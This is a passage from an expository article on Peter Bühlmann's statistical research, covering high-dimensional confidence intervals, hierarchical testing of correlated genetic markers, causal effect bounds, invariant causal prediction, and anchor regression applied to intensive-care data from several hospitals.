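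Good confidence intervals require more sparsity than good predictions. With n observations and p variables, the number of relevant variables must be small compared with √n/log(p) for intervals, but only small compared with n/log(p) for prediction. For 100 observations and 500 variables, these ratios are about 1.6 and 16. The theory also assumes that each covariate depends on only a few others, which "may not be realistic", as Bühlmann said in an undated lecture, *The Statistics-“Machine” in Data Science*.

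The simulations in the 2014 paper used these same numbers of observations and variables. With three relevant variables, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true non-zero coefficients 84–95% of the time. With 15 relevant variables and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of covariates, they did so only 44–56% of the time. Tests that should have had a 5% chance of any false finding produced at least one in 96–100% of those data sets. An analyst who doesn't know how many variables matter couldn't tell from the intervals that they were unreliable.

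### Testing groups, and a gene for root growth

On a version of the vitamin data with 71 samples, the de-sparsified Lasso found no significant genes. Correlation between variables is a large part of the problem. A coefficient measures the effect of one variable with all the others held fixed, but if two variables nearly always move together, the data contain almost no cases where one changes alone. In ordinary regression with two covariates, a correlation of 0.99 makes the confidence interval for each coefficient about seven times wider than if they were uncorrelated. Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2013), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, concluded that tests of single variables are likely to fail when the variables are strongly correlated.

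One can still ask whether at least one variable in the pair matters. Meinshausen had proposed a systematic way to do this in 2008. The analyst arranges the variables in a tree, with highly correlated ones on the same branch, and first tests whether any variable matters. If the result is significant, the analyst tests the branches below it, and continues down each branch until a test is not significant. To allow for the number of tests, the analyst multiplies each group's p-value by the total number of variables divided by the number in the group. For 1,000 variables, the factor is 10 for a group of 100 and 1,000 for a single variable. No group may have a smaller adjusted p-value than the group above it. The procedure limits the chance of any false finding in the whole tree to a chosen level, such as 5%.

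The method narrows an association down to as few variables as the data allow. In his lecture, Bühlmann described an analysis of seven diseases that used about 380,000 genetic markers per person. For five of the diseases, including type 1 diabetes, the method found single markers or small groups. For bipolar disorder and hypertension, it found only groups of 1,000 to 20,000 markers, which is evidence of a genetic association but hardly narrows down its location.

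*A multi-marker association method for genome-wide association studies* (Klasen, Barbez and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data on 201 natural strains of thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The team, which included Bühlmann, Meinshausen and Lukas Meier of ETH, looked for genetic markers associated with the length of the meristem, the growth zone of the root. Related plants share markers all over the genome, so testing one marker at a time produces many false associations. The standard correction for relatedness also removes some real ones. The team instead modelled the markers together and tested them in groups.

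The researchers selected markers with the Lasso on a random part of the plants, tested groups of markers on the remaining plants, and combined the results of 500 such splits. They did not use the de-sparsified Lasso. In simulations with 50 causal locations in the genome, their method found 8.5 on average, compared with 6.7 for the standard method, and both made very few false findings.

They found four significant groups of markers in the root data. According to the paper, an earlier study had already reported the strongest, so only three were new. The second strongest group consisted of three markers in two neighbouring genes. One of these genes, *PEPR2*, codes for a receptor involved in the plant's immune defence. In his lecture slides, Bühlmann calls all four groups new. He also gives 214,051 markers for the root study, but the paper reports that figure for the larger panel of plants in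 its simulations.

The team then compared 57 normal seedlings with 67 in which *PEPR2* did not work. The mutants had shorter meristems (p = 0.0007), but the difference was not significant when the seeds had a longer cold treatment before germination (p = 0.1992).

Klasen and colleagues concluded that the association they had found was causal. The experiment supports the narrower claim that disabling *PEPR2* shortens the meristem under some growing conditions. The differences between natural strains are smaller than the loss of a working gene, and the team did not test the neighbouring gene or the other two new groups. Still, a statistical method had picked out a few markers from a whole genome, and disabling one of the genes had an effect.

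Bühlmann took the result as a sign that, for genes, "regression (almost) does the job" of finding causes. A root cannot change the genes the plant inherited, so any effect must run from the genes to the root. His "almost" referred to hidden confounders, unmeasured factors related to both the genes and the trait.

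## From causal inference to prediction under changed conditions

Inherited genes are an unusually easy case. With most other variables, a regression coefficient is a poorer guide to causes. Doctors in intensive care give drugs that raise blood pressure mainly to severely ill patients. A regression of deaths on treatments can therefore give these drugs a positive coefficient, which is useful for predicting who will die. But the coefficient doesn't show that withholding the drugs would save lives, because the severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the risk of death.

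A coefficient can mislead even without such a confounder. Regression holds the other genes fixed, but knocking out one gene changes others too. If gene A drives B and B drives C, a regression of C on A and B gives A a coefficient of zero, yet knocking out A changes C. A gene that the response switches on can also mislead, because it predicts the response well but altering it does not change the response.

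A randomized experiment would settle such questions, but experiments are often expensive, unethical or impossible. In an overview of the subject, Bühlmann pointed out, for example, that one can't easily force randomly selected people to smoke many cigarettes a day.

### Bounds on causal effects

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, worked out how much one can learn without an experiment. Their method, IDA, uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Several diagrams can fit the same data. If A and C are correlated but become independent after accounting for B, then A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit. Changing A affects C only in the first. If A and C are independent but both correlate with B, only A → B ← C fits, so the effect of A on B can be estimated.

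The method has three steps:

1. Find the diagrams that agree with the pattern of dependence in the data.
2. For each diagram, regress the response on the covariate of interest and that covariate's direct causes. The covariate's coefficient is its total effect if the diagram is right.
3. Collect these coefficients. The smallest in absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect.

All of this assumes no hidden confounders and no feedback loops, and living cells have plenty of both. It was therefore important to test IDA against real experiments, as *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (2010) did. Maathuis, Bühlmann and their colleagues used 63 measurements of yeast without any knock-outs, covering 5,360 genes, to predict what 231 single-gene knock-outs would do to all the other genes. They compared these predictions, about 1.2 million effects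 in total, with the results of real knock-out experiments. IDA found many more of the large effects than the Lasso did.

In his Neyman Lecture, Bühlmann said that such predictions are useful even if they miss the true causal effects, as long as they beat ordinary regression, because a biologist can use them to decide which experiments to do first.

### Invariant causal prediction

IDA treats all the data as coming from one source. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, published in a journal in 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen instead used differences between sources. An environment is one of several conditions under which data on the same variables were collected, such as normal yeast or yeast with knock-outs. If a regression includes all the direct causes of the response and nothing else, its coefficients and the distribution of its residuals should be the same in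 every environment, a property called invariance. Economists had known since the 1940s that causal relations are invariant, but inferring causes from invariance was new.

Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, so that Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variance of X is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. These are the regressions of Y on each possible set of covariates:

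| Covariates | First environment | Second environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Residual variance 2 | Residual variance 5 | No |
| X | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | The same | Yes |
| Z | Coefficient 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | No |
| X and Z | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | The same | Yes |

Two sets pass, and one of them contains Z, which is an effect of Y. Invariant causal prediction therefore keeps only the variables that appear in every passing set. Here that leaves X, which is the right answer.

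With real data, the analyst tests each set at a significance level α, such as 5%. The probability that the final selection contains any variable that is not a direct cause is then at most α. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and if it passes, no other variable can be in every accepted set. Even thousands of tests need no correction for their number, because the guarantee depends only on the test of the set of direct causes.

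The analyst does not have to know which variables the environments changed, but the environments must not act directly on the response. The basic version also assumes that the relation is linear and that no hidden variable affects both the response and its causes.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often selects no variables. If the environments hardly differ, or differ only in Z, the regression without covariates passes the test, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. Either of two closely correlated causes can also replace the other in the regression, so that one accepted set contains only the first and another only the second, and the intersection contains neither. If every set fails the test, some assumption is wrong, and the method again selects nothing.

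Peters and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives on simulated data from 100 settings. Its error rate stayed at or below 5%, while those of the other methods reached 40% and more. But it was the best method for finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

They also returned to yeast, with a newer data set of 6,170 genes, 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. There were too many subsets of genes to test them all, so they first used L2Boosting to pick ten candidates for each response. They predicted each knock-out's effects without using its data, and counted a prediction as correct if the target gene's activity after the knock-out fell in the outermost 1% of its normal range on either side. Of the eight significant pairs they could check, six were correct. Random guessing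 is right 9.2% of the time, so it would get at least six right about once in 70,000 attempts if the pairs were independent. IDA, which used only the normal samples, got two of its top eight right, which could easily happen by chance.

This is good evidence that invariance carries causal information, but the two errors matter because Peters and colleagues had set the error level to give a 99% chance of no false pairs if the assumptions held. They thought the assumptions probably did not hold, and listed possible reasons such as hidden variables, nonlinear relations and faulty experiments. The results also depended on a check that the model fitted reasonably well. With a looser check, only nine of 21 pairs were correct.

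Environments can also come from observational data. In data on 4,739 American pupils, Peters and colleagues split the sample by whether a pupil lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of getting a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 sets of covariates, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero: test scores, with a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree, with a negative one. The findings are plausible, but they require that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree. This is doubtful, since pupils near a college can live at home, which makes college cheaper.

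### Anchor regression

Knowing the causes also helps with prediction. Bühlmann described the causal coefficients as the solution to a worst-case problem. Among all linear predictions, the one that uses them has the smallest maximum error across environments that can change the covariates by any amount but don't alter the mechanism producing the response. But real changes are rarely that extreme, and guarding against the worst case makes predictions less accurate in ordinary conditions.

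Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise. An anchor variable is an observed variable, such as the hospital or the year, that drives differences between parts of the data and is not itself affected by the other variables in the model. Anchor regression splits each residual into the part that a linear regression on the anchors explains and the part that it doesn't. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

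mean of (unexplained part)² + γ × mean of (explained part)².

If the anchor is the hospital, the part of the residuals it explains is the average residual in each hospital. A large γ therefore penalizes a model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another.

With γ = 0, the method fits only the variation within hospitals. With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, which gives least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a technique from economics that uses only the variation due to the anchors. That technique gives the causal coefficient if the anchors affect the response only through the covariates.

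A small example shows the trade-off. Let A be the anchor and H a hidden confounder, and let

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + H + noise,

where A, H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Anchor regression gives 1 + 1/(γ + 2), so least squares gives 1.33. The table shows the mean squared error when the variance of A changes after the model has been fitted:

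| γ | Coefficient | Variance of A: 0 | 1 (as fitted) | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 26.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.54 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the variance of A rises from 1 to 10, the error of least squares increases by 1.00, and that of γ = 10 by only about 0.06. The causal coefficient has the same error throughout, but it has the lowest error of the four only in the last column.

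Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for linear models in general, the quantity that anchor regression minimizes equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts up to a certain size. The square of that size is proportional to γ. In the example, γ = 10 gives the best protection against any shift in X of up to √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations of A.

The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchors moved the training data. In the example, A moves X but not H. If the variance of H rises from 1 to 10 instead, the error of the causal coefficient increases from 2 to 11, while that of least squares increases only from 1.67 to 5.67. Anchor regression can protect against shifts in H if an anchor acts on H. It then no longer recovers the causal coefficient, but the guarantee still holds. Bühlmann has called the result of such relaxed assumptions a "diluted form of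 causality".

### Nine intensive-care databases

Hospitals are a natural test of prediction under changed conditions because they differ in their patients, equipment and treatment policies. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2026, first released in 2025), Londschien, Burger and colleagues, including Bühlmann, studied 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. They predicted kidney and circulatory failure, and blood levels of creatinine and lactate, which are warning signs of these conditions.

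Linear models may be too simple for such data, so the team developed anchor boosting. It adds small decision trees one at a time, each reducing the anchor regression objective instead of the plain squared error. The theorem for linear models doesn't apply to anchor boosting.

The team used the database as the anchor and tested each model on a database it had not been fitted to. Compared with the same boosting method without the anchor penalty, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by around 1% in four databases and by about 3% in data from a Chinese children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, a measure of how well the model detects rare events improved by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital. Other databases and tasks showed little or no gain.

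A 1% gain can matter more than it sounds. On an older database from Boston, a model fitted only to local patients needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match ordinary boosting. At the children's hospital, although the anchor model's percentage gain was larger, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match it.

These figures show what a well-chosen γ can achieve, but choosing it is difficult. Cross-validation, leaving out one database at a time, typically gave a value between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues thought such values reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most unusual ones, where the method can help most.

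The study may be more useful for its practical advice on combining outside data with a hospital's own, which depends on how many local patients there are:

- **Very few:** use the model fitted to outside data as it is.
- **More:** keep the structure of that model's trees but update their predictions with the local patients.
- **Many:** ignore the outside data and fit a new model.

For five of the six main databases, the outside data helped as much as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would have. They stopped helping once a hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, the outside data helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients.

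### When causal knowledge is worth having

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), from ETH and Columbia University, also study the second of these cases, where there is some local data but not much. They ask when knowing about invariance provably improves predictions in a new setting, and conclude that this depends on how much the candidate models differ in accuracy there.

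In their example, an illness has two causes and two symptoms. In the new setting, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, while the second symptom still depends on the illness as before. A model with all four variables has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. A model without the shifted symptom always has an error of 1/2. The full model is better until t reaches about 1.2, even though it is not invariant. A model with only the two causes has an error of 1, so it is never the best choice.

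Invariant causal prediction can do much worse. If the original environments differed only in the first cause, it selects only that variable. The selection is correct, since the variable is a cause, but if another cause shifts, the prediction error is 2 + t², or 11 when t = 3.

A forecaster who doesn't know t has to use data from the new setting to choose between the models. Suppose the best candidate has a very small avoidable error, and the next best is worse by a margin Δ. Kostin and colleagues proved that with far fewer than 1/Δ observations from the new setting, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error of about the size of Δ, even with unlimited data from the old setting. With enough new observations, their procedure matches the best candidate. The number needed grows with 1/Δ and with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and it has a minimum that depends on the number of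 covariates. The procedure also guards against doing much worse than a model fitted only to the new data.

Large shifts usually make Δ large, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot. This agrees with the theory of anchor regression, but it also means that when shifts are small, a small sample may not be enough to obtain the benefit. The theorems cover linear models, so they do not directly explain the results for boosted trees in intensive care.

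Kostin and colleagues also tried their procedure on human gene expression data, using nine genes to predict a tenth. None of the 512 possible sets of covariates passed the invariance test, so they had to start from all 512 models, without any causal knowledge. They attributed the failure to the many unmeasured variables.

Another of their tests used the Causal Chambers, computer-controlled physical devices that Juan Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann presented in 2025 as a testbed for AI methods. Researchers can change parts of a chamber, such as the light sources in a tunnel, and compare a method's conclusions with well-understood physical effects.

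### The case for reliable AI

Bühlmann has argued for reliability in AI on similar grounds. In 2019, when ETH launched its data science initiative, he stressed the need to know when an application is reliable. Data from several sources, the subject of his 2024 Wald Lecture, at least allow researchers to check whether a relation holds across them. In his Rouse Ball Lecture in 2025 and his Milan colloquium in 2026, he called for validating methods in real use.

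The intensive-care results support that call. A guarantee against shifts of a given size is of limited use to a hospital that doesn't know how much its patients differ from those in the training data, and it needs data from its own wards to find out.
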